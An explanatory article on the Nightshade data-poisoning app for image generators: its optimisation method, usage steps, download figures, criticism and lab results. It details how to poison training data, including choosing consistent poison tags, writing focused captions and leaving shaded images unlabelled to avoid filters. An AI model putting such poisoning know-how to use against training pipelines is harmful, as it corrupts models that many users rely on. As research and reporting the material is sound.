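# The January 2024 release of Nightshade v1.0 and how artists took it up

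## What Nightshade does and what was released in January 2024

Nightshade is a free desktop app from the SAND Lab, a University of Chicago computer science group led by Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. Artists run their pictures through it before posting them online. The app changes the pixels slightly, so that a person sees much the same picture but an image-generating AI model trained on it learns something false about what it shows. If enough of these pictures enter the training data, a request for a dog may produce a cat. This is data poisoning, which means putting altered examples into training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Version 1.0 came out in January 2024, ten months after the same lab released Glaze, an app that hides an artist's style from models meant to copy it.

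### How image generators learn, and why artists objected

Programs such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney turn a written prompt into a picture. Their makers train them on web images paired with text, often the "alt text" that a web page stores to describe the image. One well-known collection, LAION-5B, lists more than 5 billion such pairs from 3 billion web pages. Such collections go through little filtering beyond the removal of very short captions and obvious mismatches between text and image, according to *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), the dissertation of Nightshade's lead author.

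In Stable Diffusion and similar models, a component called a feature extractor compresses each training image into a set of numbers, called its features. A second component, the generator, learns to produce matching features from the image's caption. When someone later types "a dog in snow", the generator produces the features it has learned to associate with those words, and a decoder turns them into pixels. In Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), Zhao describes this as two balls joined by a thin connector. One ball holds how words relate to each other, the other holds colour, shape and texture, and Nightshade attacks the connector between them.

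This training produces a base model, the general image generator that all of a company's users share. Training one from scratch takes a lot of computing (more than 150,000 hours of GPU time for one early version of Stable Diffusion), so companies often update an existing base model with newly collected data, a practice called continuous training. Anyone with a copy of a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of images. Fine-tuning takes much less computing. Shan estimates that imitating one artist takes about 20 pictures and under 20 minutes on a low-end graphics card.

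Artists objected to the scraping of their work and to AI imitation of it. Greg Rutkowski, who has painted for *Magic: The Gathering* and *Dungeons & Dragons*, heard from fans in 2022 that people were using his name as a prompt, and a web search for it then turned up AI copies instead of his own work. Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers, told Scientific American (*Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*) that several would-be clients left her waiting list and used generated images instead, often ones that resembled her style. These individual accounts don't measure lost income, but they explain the mood among artists when the lab's tools came out. The painter Karla Ortiz also objected to the datasets. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, built a commercial product on LAION-5B, an openly available collection, and Ortiz called this "data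 laundering" because it left the owners of the images with little legal recourse. LAION says it indexes links and stores no images. In January 2023 Ortiz and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and an amended complaint later that year added Runway. AI companies defend scraping as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some reuse of earlier work for a new purpose.

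### From Glaze to the Nightshade paper

The lab took up the subject after Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, e-mailed in 2022 to ask whether Fawkes, the lab's tool for protecting photographs against facial recognition, would work on paintings. It would not, but Van Deun also mentioned an online town hall that artists were holding that November, and Zhao joined it and offered to help. According to Chicago magazine, Ortiz asked there for a tool that would make image generators produce bananas whenever someone put an artist's name into a prompt.

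Before Nightshade, the lab released Glaze in March 2023, after asking some 1,200 professional artists how much visible alteration they would tolerate in their work. Glaze made it harder to copy a particular artist but did not affect the base models. Zhao, quoted in InformationWeek's *A Lesson in Nightshade and Defenses Against GenAI Content Abuses*, said that artists also needed a way to push back against unlicensed scraping for training. The lab posted a paper on Nightshade, "Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models", in late October 2023 and released the app in January 2024.

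### How the poisoning works

The crudest way to poison an image generator needs no special software. People post pictures of cats with the alt text "a picture of a dog", and if enough of them do it, a model trained on these images will start to connect "dog" with cats. Shawn Shan, the paper's lead author, described this method to Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*. He also explained its weakness, which is that a person can immediately see that the text doesn't match the picture, and many automatic filters can detect the mismatch too. Nightshade keeps the caption accurate and hides features of a cat in the pixels. For a picture of a dog, the method works as follows.

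1. Pick a concept and a destination concept. The concept is the word for the object or style under attack, here "dog". The destination concept is the thing that the model should produce in its place, here a cat. The method calls for an unrelated destination, though "unrelated" is fairly loose, as the lab's favourite example shows.
2. Ask an open-source image generator for "a photo of cat" and keep the result, which the paper calls an anchor image. A generated cat serves better than a photograph because it is close to the model's own standard version of a cat.
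3. Take a real picture of a dog and search for a small change to its pixels that brings its features close to those of the anchor.
4. Post the altered picture with an honest description, so that the word "dog" travels with it.

The third step is an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the formula that Shan gives is:

minimise over δ:  ‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

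Here x is the original dog picture, a is the generated cat picture, and δ is the change to the dog picture's pixels, which is the only thing the search can vary. F is the open-source model's feature extractor. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered dog picture and those of the cat picture, so making it small gives the altered dog picture features similar to the cat's.

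Painting a cat over the dog would satisfy the first term, but the second term prevents this. LPIPS is a score for how different two images look, designed to follow human judgement more closely than a count of changed pixels, and p is a soft limit on visible change, which the paper sets at 0.07. As long as the change scores below 0.07, the bracket is zero and there is no penalty. Above that, the penalty grows with the excess, at a rate set by the weight α. The search can exceed the limit a little if the gain in cat-likeness outweighs the penalty, and some changes remain visible, especially to the person who painted the picture. In the lab's experiments, the search took 500 steps and about a minute and a half per image on a good graphics card.

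Suppose a company scrapes a shaded image (the lab's term for a picture that has been through Nightshade) and trains an image generator on it. The picture looks like a dog to anyone who inspects it, and its caption contains the word "dog", but the company's feature extractor compresses it into features close to those of a cat. The generator therefore gets a small push towards producing cat features for "dog". After enough such pushes, the decoder draws a cat when a user asks for a dog.

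Artists have no access to the company's model, so this works only if the company's extractor responds to the altered pixels roughly as the open-source one did. The altered images also have to reinforce one another. Ordinary dog pictures differ in pose, lighting and wording, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas shaded dog pictures all shift it towards a cat. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* therefore tells artists to confirm a poison tag, a single word for the main subject, so that the app can alter every image of that subject in the same direction. Shaded dog pictures also compete mainly with other pictures of dogs and closely related things, not with the whole training set. In the dataset that the lab examined, "dog" accounted for about 0.1% of the images.

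Some press descriptions are slightly inaccurate. Both tools change the values of existing pixels rather than adding "invisible pixels", as The Decoder wrote in its report on the release. The alteration is also not a watermark or a hidden message. VentureBeat's story on the release quoted the team's explanation that the effect should survive cropping, compression and even a screenshot because there is no separate mark to remove. Nightshade can affect an existing model only if a company keeps training it, which qualifies Scientific American's description of the tool as sabotaging existing models. If a company scraped a picture before the artist shaded it, the shading has no effect unless the company collects the new version too. Shan confirmed this to Keegan.

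### What separates Nightshade from Glaze

Glaze relies on the same gap between what people see and what a feature extractor computes, and the two apps use the same pretrained models. The apps differ in what they disguise and whose model they are meant to affect.

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes "style cloaks", alterations to images that disguise an artist's style from models fine-tuned on that artist's work. An impressionist painting of a dog still looks impressionist to a person after Glaze, but the model, which still registers a dog, may detect the style features of cubism. A mimic who fine-tunes a model on 10 or 20 such paintings gets a model that paints in the wrong style, while other people's copies of the base model are unaffected. The protection assumes that most of the mimic's training pictures have been through Glaze, which is plausible when they all come from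 one artist's website.

Nightshade disguises the subject of a picture and targets the base model, so that the error reaches everyone who uses that model. The concept it targets can also be a broad style such as "fantasy art", but the aim is to corrupt the meaning of the word, not to hide one artist's style. Nightshade has to work when shaded images are a small minority among clean ones. Glaze's technique is poorly suited to this, and when the lab tried it against base models, it worked about as well as crude mislabelling. This is why people, including the team, usually call Glaze the defensive tool and Nightshade the offensive one.

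The difference matters a good deal to individual artists. Glazing a portfolio makes it somewhat harder for others to copy the artist's style. Shading a picture leaves that style open to imitation and does little for the artist directly, because its effect depends on many other people shading pictures too.

### Version 1.0

In January 2024, the lab released a standalone app that did only the shading. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page dates version 1.0 to 18 January and describes it as an "independent app (no Glaze protection)". It advises artists whose style might attract mimics not to post pictures that are shaded but not Glazed. A tool combining Nightshade and Glaze was still in testing.

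The public announcement is dated 19 January, so accounts of the release use both 18 and 19 January. A VentureBeat article about the early downloads has "Jan. 18, 2023", but the year is a misprint. In January 2023 the lab had not yet released Glaze or written the Nightshade paper.

The lab released two versions, one for Windows 10 and 11 and one for Macs with Apple's M1, M2 or M3 chips. The Windows version could run on a compatible Nvidia graphics card or, more slowly, on the computer's main processor. The first Mac version could use only the main processor because of a problem with PyTorch, the app's machine-learning library. By April 2024 the lab had found a workaround and posted version 1.0.2, which uses the Mac's graphics hardware. The app was free but not open source, and its licence barred users from modifying the code or reselling it.

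### What the team wanted it to achieve

Shan told Keegan in 2023 that poisoned data "will damage your model if you take my data". By the time of the release, when some web users were comparing the app to a cyberattack, the team said its goal was to raise the cost of training on unlicensed images until paying artists for a licence became a viable alternative, not to break models. The two statements are compatible, because the threat of damage creates the cost. A company that scrapes without permission would have to spend money on finding and removing shaded images, or accept some risk to its product. The team spoke of a "small incremental price" on each scraped item.

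This stems from a complaint about opt-outs, which depend on AI companies' goodwill. A website can publish a robots.txt file asking automated scrapers to stay away, and some AI companies let artists put their work on a do-not-train list. The team called opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable". Zhao, on a University of Chicago podcast, called them a "mirage of consent", arguing that an artist has no technical means of proving that a given picture was used to train a given model. Small companies outside the public eye need not even claim to comply. Shan adds that a request attached to one file or website does not cover copies of the picture that other people have posted elsewhere.

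Nightshade does not need the company's cooperation, because the alteration is part of the picture and is copied with it. Shan also argued to Keegan that artists gain something even if a company learns to detect and discard shaded images, because the company then stops training on them, which is all the opt-out list was supposed to achieve.

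## How to run Nightshade, alone and with Glaze

To apply Nightshade to a finished digital painting before posting it, an illustrator selects the file in the app, sets the intensity and render quality, picks an output folder, checks the poison tag and presses Run. The University of Chicago lab explains these steps in its user guide, along with how to prepare the image beforehand and post it afterwards.

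### Preparing the computer and the picture

The Windows download is 2.6 GB and the Mac one is 255 MB. After installation, the app downloads more machine-learning libraries and pretrained models, which need about 4 GB of storage. People who already have Glaze can skip most of this, because both apps use the same files. Demand was so heavy at release that some users reported downloads taking up to eight hours, according to VentureBeat's *Nightshade, the free tool that poisons AI models, is now available*.

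To use a graphics card on Windows, the illustrator needs a supported Nvidia model with more than 4 GB of its own memory, and Nvidia's CUDA Toolkit, which lets other programs compute on the card. PyTorch, the library under both Nightshade and Glaze, has problems with three cheaper cards, the GTX 1660, 1650 and 1550, and the team says it doesn't have time to write its own drivers. An illustrator with an unsuitable card can still run the app on the computer's main processor, but it takes longer.

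The illustrator should finish any resizing or watermarking before shading, because the app calculates its changes for the exact pixels it is given and later edits disturb those changes. The team has said that the effect survives cropping and compression, so a late edit probably weakens the shading without removing it. For the best image quality, the team suggests working in PNG, which loses no detail, and converting to JPG at the end.

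### Intensity and render quality

Intensity controls how strongly the app alters the picture. A higher setting makes a stronger poison and usually leaves more visible marks. These marks show most on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, as the team acknowledged in a statement in Creative Bloq's *It's a watershed moment*. Leaves and bark should hide them fairly well, but the marks may show in a clear sky behind the trees or on the smooth skin of the girl's face.

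Lowering Nightshade's intensity does the illustrator very little harm, because the tool's effect depends on many people's pictures and a weakly shaded picture only contributes less to it. A weak Glaze setting, by contrast, would leave the illustrator's own style easier to copy. The team therefore included a low Nightshade setting for artists who care most about how their work looks.

Render quality controls how long the app searches for the best alteration at the chosen intensity. A longer search makes a stronger poison, so an artist who dislikes visible marks but can leave the computer running overnight might combine low intensity with high render quality. A reviewer for The Phoblographer ran Nightshade on a photograph at low intensity and a faster setting. That combination is the quickest and alters the image least, but it also gives the weakest poison.

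The app saves the result under the original file name in whichever folder the user selects. A separate folder is safer, since two nearly identical images with the same name are easy to confuse.

### Choosing the poison tag

Nightshade analyses the picture and suggests a tag, which the artist should check and correct if necessary. It correctly suggested "boats" for The Phoblographer's picture, but the reviewer found that it suggests tags only for single images, not for batches. Artists who want a suggestion for each picture have to load them one at a time, which is slower.

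The tag should be a single word for the main subject. In the guide's example, a picture of a girl in a forest, that word is "girl". Adding "forest" would not help, because the app poisons only one concept per image. A narrower word sometimes works better, so a picture of Supergirl should have the tag "supergirl", probably because a training set contains far fewer clean pictures of Supergirl than of girls in general. A tag can presumably be too narrow, since corrupting a word that hardly anyone types into an image generator would achieve little.

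The tag also determines which concept the model learns in place of the subject. In the guide's example, a model learns that a "car" has four legs, a tail and a large black-and-white body, like a cow. The effect is strongest when every artist's shaded images of cars push the model towards the same concept. The steps in the guide therefore don't ask artists to choose that concept. Artists only have to name the subject correctly, so people who have never been in contact can push a model in the same direction.

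A wrong tag undermines this. Suppose the app proposes "tree" for the painting and the illustrator doesn't notice. The app then alters the picture as it would alter a tree, but the caption still describes a girl. Training on that pair shifts what a model associates with the word "girl" in a different way than other shaded pictures of girls do. The mistake isn't obvious in the finished file, so the best time to catch it is before pressing Run.

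The same word should also appear online in the picture's alt text, caption or nearby text. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) recommend text that concentrates on the key concept, for much the same reason that the alterations should all point in one direction. "A girl in a forest" is a suitable caption for the painting, but "Untitled no. 14" would give the model nothing to connect with the altered features.

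### Running the app and posting the result

Run time depends mostly on the hardware. In the lab's experiments, each image took a minute and a half on a Titan RTX, a high-end Nvidia card. The guide gives the example of a 20-minute job on a CPU, which can take five hours if other programs are using the computer's memory. The remedy is to close web browsers, Word, PowerPoint and large games first. The guide still lists Macs as running on the CPU, although version 1.0.2 lets them use their graphics hardware. The Phoblographer's reviewer also wanted a sound to mark the end of processing.

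When posting the picture, the illustrator should describe its subject honestly but not mention that it is shaded. The team advises against announcing this on social media or in online galleries, even as a protest or a warning, because a company could search for the word "Nightshaded" and discard every picture that carries it. Shaded pictures can still be detected without the label. LightShed, a detection tool from 2025, identified them with 99.98% accuracy in tests that the University of Cambridge reported.

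### Adding Glaze

Nightshade does not protect an artist's style from imitation, so an image treated with Nightshade alone is not ready to post if others might copy that style. On its download page, the University of Chicago team recommends running Nightshade first and then running Glaze on the result. An artist with no recognisable style, such as someone posting plain reference photographs, has less reason to use Glaze.

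Running Nightshade and then Glaze takes longer than running one tool and can leave more visible marks. The team also writes in the user guide that the tools "step on each other's toes a bit". Each app calculates its changes for the pixels it receives, so Glaze partly disturbs the changes Nightshade has just made.

Published instructions differ on whether to run Glaze or Nightshade first. On 29 January 2024, VentureBeat reported that the researchers advised using Glaze first and Nightshade second. The project's download page and user guide give the opposite order, as does The Decoder's *Artists can now poison their AI foes with Nightshade*. The project's own pages are the better guide for artists.

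At the release, the team had not finished testing Nightshade and Glaze on the same image. Zhao told VentureBeat that the team had warned people about this and asked them to wait before posting images treated only with Nightshade. Artists replied that they would run both programs, even though this took more time and had "more visible impact on the art". The advice on which tool to run first was therefore a stopgap for people who were going to combine them anyway.

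An outside group, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), later examined the combination in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. They used the default settings to make four versions of each of nine pictures in different styles: untouched, Glazed, shaded, and shaded and then Glazed. They then ran all 36 images through LightShed to compare how it represented them internally. The versions of each picture were close together because they showed the same thing, but within each group the shaded-then-Glazed version overlapped with the Glazed one, while the version that was only shaded was separate.

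Martin and colleagues concluded that whichever tool an artist applies last dominates the result. If so, applying Glaze last makes sense for artists who mainly want to protect their style. But the researchers never tried applying Glaze first, so Glaze may leave the stronger trace in either order. They also found that using both tools made the alterations easier to detect, a drawback for artists hoping to get shaded pictures past a company's filters. They did not train an image generator on the pictures, so they couldn't measure how much of the poison remains after Glazing.

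Artists whose computers cannot run Glaze well can use WebGlaze, a service the University of Chicago team launched in August 2023. It does the Glazing on rented Amazon servers and works in any browser, including on a phone. The team recommends it for people with Macs, older PCs or unsupported graphics cards. WebGlaze is free because research grants pay for it, but artists need an invitation, which the team gives to any human artist who doesn't use generative AI tools. Artists who work only on a phone or tablet can Glaze their pictures this way but still need a Mac or PC to run the Nightshade app.

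### Licence terms

Anyone who installs Nightshade has to accept its licence, which bans modifying the code and reselling the app. Users may run it only on machines they control, and they may not copy or distribute it, or "otherwise use the Software for any commercial purpose", as quoted by VentureBeat. Read literally, the last ban might cover an illustrator who shades a portfolio to win commissions. But the lab made the app for working artists, so it is very unlikely to have meant to exclude them. A company that charged customers for shading their pictures would breach the licence much more clearly.

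The app does not check who made a picture. VentureBeat pointed out that nothing technical prevents someone from shading AI-generated images or another person's art.

### Later versions and the promised tools

The app has changed little since its release. Desktop Insights' *Nightshade*, a software tracker's entry for the Mac app, dates version 1.0.1 to 3 February 2024 and version 1.0.2 to 2 April 2024. The second update fixed an error on M1 Macs that stopped the app from using graphics hardware it had detected. The Windows download stayed at 1.0.

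Version 1.0.2 was still the latest on the project's own page in May 2026. The *nightshade* entry in Homebrew, a widely used catalogue of Mac software, gave the same number that April. One listing, CaskNews' *Nightshade vs Glaze*, shows version 1.1, but it is unreliable on this point because it also describes Glaze as open source and Nightshade's code as last changed nine years ago, long before the app existed.

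Nightshade may be unable to use Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards, which came out after its last update, and may have to run on the main processor instead. Glaze relies on the same library and needed a new version, 2.2, to support these cards.

In January 2024 Zhao expected a combined Nightshade and Glaze tool to take "at least a month, maybe more". The download page still listed it as in testing in May 2026. Shan and colleagues' Glaze home page advertises Glaze 2.2 and links to Nightshade as a separate project, with no mention of a combined tool. It seems the lab never released one and artists who want both effects still have to run two programs.

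Zhao also told VentureBeat that the lab would "likely do an open source version at some point", but there is no sign of that either. The lab has taken the opposite approach with Glaze, keeping its code private to make attacks harder to design. Publishing Nightshade's code would let outsiders check and repair the app, but it would also help companies detect or remove the shading.

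## How many people downloaded it and what is known about its use

People downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in its first five days and more than 2 million times by March 2025. It is far less clear how much they used it. A few artists have described their routines, and one survey happened to include some users, but nobody seems to have counted the images online that were altered with it.

### The download figures

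On 20 January 2024, a day after the public announcement, the team posted on social media that requests from around the world had saturated the university's campus network link. The team said these were "just legit downloads" and not a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with requests to knock it offline. DailyAI reproduced the post and wrote that the team had at first suspected a cyberattack, but nothing in the post suggests that.

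The team put copies of the app on two other servers to spread the load. The size of the Windows file helps explain the eight-hour waits. If all 250,000 downloads had been the 2.6 GB Windows version, the servers would have sent 650 terabytes in five days, an average of 12 gigabits per second. The Mac version is a tenth of the size, so the true total was lower.

The 250,000 figure comes from an e-mail that Zhao sent to VentureBeat. He wrote that he had expected "extremely high enthusiasm" but "still underestimated it". Shan and colleagues repeat the number in the published version of the Nightshade paper, but this isn't independent confirmation, since Zhao co-wrote the paper.

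Glaze had been downloaded 2.2 million times by then, according to Zhao. That is about 7,000 downloads a day over the ten months since its release, compared with 50,000 a day for Nightshade in its first five days. The comparison favors Nightshade, because Glaze presumably had its own launch rush and had also built an audience that was waiting for Nightshade.

By March 2025, Nightshade had been downloaded more than 2 million times and Glaze more than 5 million, according to Chicago magazine. Nightshade therefore averaged a little over 4,000 downloads a day after its first five days, far fewer than at launch but still a lot for a specialist app that can take hours to process a picture.

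The later figures are harder to use because neither source counts Nightshade separately. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*, published some time after March 2025, gives more than 8.8 million downloads for Glaze and Nightshade together. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, which is undated, gives almost 7 million for Glaze alone. The two figures may not date from about the same time. If they do, Nightshade still had roughly 2 million downloads and had grown little since March 2025. The team doesn't seem to have published a count for Nightshade alone in 2026.

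### Why downloads say little about use

One person could download Nightshade more than once, so the number of downloads differs from the number of people who downloaded it. Someone whose eight-hour download failed near the end had to start again, someone with two computers needed two copies, and Mac users who wanted the April 2024 graphics fix had to download the app again. Some people, including The Phoblographer's reviewer and Martin and colleagues, downloaded it only to examine it.

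VentureBeat compared the first 250,000 downloads with the 2.67 million artists that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts in the country. This comparison is probably a poor guide to how many American artists took up the tool, because it would mean that almost one in ten had it at that point and three-quarters had it by March 2025, which is hard to believe. Zhao thought, from reactions on social media, that the downloads came from all over the world, but the team had not looked up their locations.

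The figures also don't show how many pictures people shaded. One person might install the app, find that it is too slow or leaves marks on a clear sky, and never open it again, while another might shade hundreds of pictures. The app runs on the user's own computer, and the team has published no count of images. Some shaded pictures never go online, companies miss or filter out others, and nobody has published an estimate of how many end up in training data.

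According to Scientific American, Zhao said that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded Nightshade and begun deploying it. The team's download figures broadly support the claim about downloads, but there is no published data on how many people have deployed it.

Outsiders would struggle to find out how many images have been shaded. A search for pictures labelled as shaded would miss those by artists who followed the University of Chicago guide and left them unlabelled. A researcher could run a detector such as LightShed over a large scraped collection. But even at its reported accuracy of 99.98%, a detector would misjudge about a million images in a collection of 5 billion, which could easily exceed the number of shaded images there.

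### Artists who use it

Kelly McKernan, one of the artists who sued Stability AI and Midjourney, was among the first to use the app, according to VentureBeat's story on the release. Kim Van Deun, whose email first got the lab involved in the subject, told Chicago magazine that she prefers to use Nightshade when she uploads her work. She expects it to have more impact than Glaze, even though Glaze is the tool that would protect her own style.

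Mignon Zakuga, the book-cover illustrator who lost potential clients to generated images, gives the fullest account of using Nightshade. Zakuga tested both apps before their release and now runs each finished piece through Nightshade and then Glaze before uploading it. Processing one image can take hours, and the changes are sometimes visible. "It's not my favorite thing," Zakuga told Scientific American, calling the marks a "necessary sacrifice".

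Few artists could treat a whole back catalogue this way. DailyAI reports that Nightshade takes 30 to 180 minutes per image, depending on the settings. A portfolio of 200 pictures would therefore take 100 to 600 hours, not counting the time to run Glaze. Artists with slower machines have good reason to use Nightshade only on new work, especially since companies may have already scraped many of their old pictures.

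When the figure of 250,000 downloads came out, the campaigner Jon Lam congratulated the team but told other artists, "Downloading is only the first step!!" The next steps were to shade or Glaze their pictures and upload them.

These artists are not a random sample of the people who downloaded Nightshade. The paper's acknowledgements thank McKernan, Zakuga and Lam by name, and Van Deun had been in touch with the lab since 2022. Their accounts show that working artists can fit the app into their routine if they care enough about the cause, but are a poor guide to what an illustrator with no link to the lab did after downloading it.

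### Surveys of artists

A survey by researchers in San Diego and Chicago, reported in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu et al., 2024), comes closest to measuring use. It was mainly about robots.txt files and covered 203 artists who share their work online. Of these, 169 (83%) had taken some action because of AI-generated art, and 71% of that group used Glaze. That is about 120 artists, or 59% of the whole sample. UC San Diego's press release, *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?*, rounds the 71% to "two-thirds", which readers could take to mean two-thirds of everyone surveyed.

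The survey has no such figure for Nightshade. Its questionnaire gave artists a list of actions to tick, which included Glaze but not Nightshade. Some artists wrote in Nightshade under "other", but Liu and colleagues do not report how many. Any such count would be too low, because people are more likely to tick a listed option than to think of an unlisted one and type it.

The Glaze figure is probably too high for artists in general. Liu and colleagues recruited participants through artists' social circles and professional networks, including private Discord channels, and asked them to pass the survey on. Zhao is a co-author, so these circles may well have included many people who already followed the lab's work. More of the sample had used Glaze than had heard of robots.txt, a far older and simpler measure, which only 41% knew of before the survey.

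A newer survey covers artists' attitudes but not their use of these tools. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional artists between October 2025 and January 2026, after checking the portfolios or other credentials of those they recruited online. About 99% disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly, and 80% believed they were competing with it. The researchers warn that a survey on this subject may attract people with strong negative views.

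Such feelings give artists a motive to poison training data, but they have other ways to resist. Participants described turning off AI features in Photoshop, giving up Adobe's software and choosing clients who don't want generated images. None of these steps takes hours of processing or leaves marks on a picture. Two years after the release, Jiang and colleagues wrote that usage patterns for Glaze, Nightshade and similar tools "remain understudied".

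### Interest from companies

A film studio or game publisher could shade far more pictures than a single illustrator and could agree on targets with other firms. Shan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of Disney shading its pictures of Cinderella while coordinating with other owners on a shared concept such as "mermaid".

The paper reports that, after the release, the team began discussions with several companies in different creative industries that wanted to use Nightshade on their copyrighted work. Chicago magazine wrote in March 2025 that entertainment companies had approached the lab. Neither source names the companies, and no company seems to have announced since then that it shades its images.

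The lack of public news is only weak evidence that the talks failed. A company that shaded its pictures would have the same reason as an artist to keep quiet about it. It would presumably need a separate agreement with the university, because the app's licence bans commercial use. Still, after almost three years, one might expect at least one company to have used the threat publicly.

The makers of image generators have shown less interest, at least in public. The team informed Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI of the work before publishing the paper. In January 2024, Zhao told VentureBeat that the team had not heard directly from the model makers and did not expect to.

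### The charge that Nightshade is an attack

When some web users called Nightshade a cyberattack, the team denied wanting to break models. The team itself used the word "attack" in the title of its paper and in the user guide, which describes Nightshade to artists as "a poison attack". Security researchers use the term for any deliberate way of making a system misbehave, whether or not it is legal or justified, but most people reading about the app would not have known that.

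Entrepreneur reported that one critic went further and called the app "illegal" hacking. In a forum thread about VentureBeat's story, an anonymous commenter who saw nothing morally wrong with Nightshade suggested how it might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The act covers computers used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes almost any machine an AI company owns. It forbids deliberately damaging such a computer without authorisation, and a company might argue that a corrupted model counts as damage.

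The legal argument has an obvious weakness because the artist never touches the company's computers. The artist posts a picture on a website, and the company's own scraper takes it. According to The Week, Zhao has compared the tool to hot sauce and said that the real issue is consent and compensation. The legal argument appears never to have reached a court, and an AI company that sued would have to explain in public how it came to train on the picture.

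Critics also worry that Nightshade could harm systems unrelated to copying art. When asked at a University of Chicago convention, Zhao said Nightshade could not interfere with older kinds of AI such as image classifiers.

Soon after Glaze's release, someone added it to a user-reported list of viruses, and people who downloaded it then got malware warnings. Zhao blames "tech bros", though nobody knows who did it. The lab has also had support from a group of middle-school pupils in Washington, D.C., who held a bake sale to raise money for Glaze and Nightshade.

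### Nightshade in the protests of 2026

By 2026, Nightshade was one of several tools that people recommended to each other for spoiling AI training data. In July, Foley (2026) reported in *This free font "poisons" AI* on ShieldFont, a free typeface designed to pollute unauthorised training on text. In October, SugarRhi~ (2026) listed ShieldFont for writers and Nightshade for photographers and visual artists in the Substack post *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE*. Nightshade, last updated two and a half years earlier, was the only tool on the list for poisoning image generators.

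The list also shows how loosely people now use the word "poison". It includes AdNauseam, which clicks on hidden adverts to confuse advertisers' tracking, and TrackMeNot, which obscures a person's web searches, though neither has much to do with training an image generator. The post had 207 likes, but likes are no better than downloads as a measure of how many people use Nightshade on their pictures.

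Some people in this movement want more than the Chicago team does. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the aim as making those systems useless and warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. Nightshade would pose little threat to a company that paid for its training images, but payment would not satisfy someone who wants the models to stop working.

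The scraping that artists complained about in 2022 has not stopped. Cara, a social platform for artists run by the photographer Zhang Jingna, uses "NoAI" tags to ask AI companies not to scrape it. *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that scrapers still targeted Cara three times in August 2026 and that Zhang had to bear the costs. In November 2023, Zhang told Michigan Public (2023) that she planned to build Glaze and Nightshade into Cara. With Nightshade built in, artists could shade pictures as they uploaded them, without needing a powerful computer, and scrapers that ignored the tags would collect shaded pictures along with the rest.

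## Whether Nightshade could affect the models of large companies

In the lab's own tests, about 100 shaded images were enough to make an image generator draw the wrong thing for a given word. But those tests used models from 2022 and 2023 and much smaller training runs than a large company's. No company is known to have found such damage in a commercial model. The detection tool LightShed can also clean shaded images.

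### The critics' arguments

Companies train on hundreds of millions or even billions of images, so a few thousand shaded ones might seem too few to matter. Shan and colleagues say this was the common assumption before their paper. Earlier attacks on image classifiers typically had to poison 20% or more of the training data, which for a large image generator would mean many millions of pictures. Zhao partly agreed in October 2023, telling MIT Technology Review that real damage to larger models would take thousands of poisoned samples, according to AIPressRoom's repost, *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*.

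Technical commenters at the app's launch thought companies could clean the pictures, for example by shrinking each one slightly and enlarging it again with another AI model. This could destroy the fine changes that Nightshade depends on. Some also said that companies now select their training images and write new captions for them instead of using raw web data.

Other critics doubt that the method will work on future models. Micah Goldblum, a New York University computer scientist who has developed similar tools, told Scientific American that new models could make such tools obsolete, particularly if the models work more like the human brain. Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo said of Glaze and Nightshade, "These are not future-proof tools." At the release, MediaNama (2024) reported that the Chicago team had also warned that AI companies would probably find ways around Nightshade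 in the long run.

### What the lab tested

Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on 1 million captioned images, which took eight days on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. They also continued training three finished models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd), each on 100,000 new images plus the poisoned ones. An appendix gives the size of these updates as 50,000 images, which would make the poison a larger share of the data.

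The team attacked 121 concepts, 91 of them objects and 30 art styles. For each one, they asked the poisoned model for 1,000 images and used a classifier to measure the share that did not show the concept. This share, the attack success rate, was below 8% for clean models. The team also had 185 people rate a sample of the images.

Crude mislabelling needed 500 to 1,000 images to work well. With Nightshade, 50 images gave a success rate of 70 to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. Many of the generated pictures that still showed the right subject were malformed. One example was a dog with six legs. With 25 shaded images in the training data, people rated only 40% of the correct pictures as usable.

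Rewording the prompt did little to avoid the poison. After the team poisoned a concept in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 images, the model also failed on 76% of requests for the most closely related concepts, as "puppy" is to "dog". It failed on 5% of requests for distant concepts, no more than a clean model did.

The team also shaded images using one model and tested them on another. With 200 images, the success rate was between 72% and 90%, depending on the pair of models.

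Poisoning many concepts at once did the most damage. When the team attacked 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 images each, the model performed worse overall than an image generator from 2017. Even pictures of a seashell, which the team hadn't targeted, came out badly. Similar damage to the model trained from scratch required poisoning 500 concepts.

### The same numbers at a company's scale

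A hundred shaded images can make up a large share of an update's pictures of one concept. If "dog" accounts for 0.1% of a 100,000-image update, the update contains about 100 clean pictures of dogs, so 100 shaded ones would equal them in number. It is still striking that they could override what the model had learned earlier from an average of 986,000 related images per concept. But a company that updated its model with 100 million images would, at the same rate, add about 100,000 clean pictures of dogs, and nobody has tested how many shaded ones it would take to compete with those.

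Causing the general breakdown took far more poisoned images. Attacking 250 concepts with 100 images each takes 25,000 images, a fifth of the total when added to 100,000 clean ones. Older attacks on classifiers needed about the same share.

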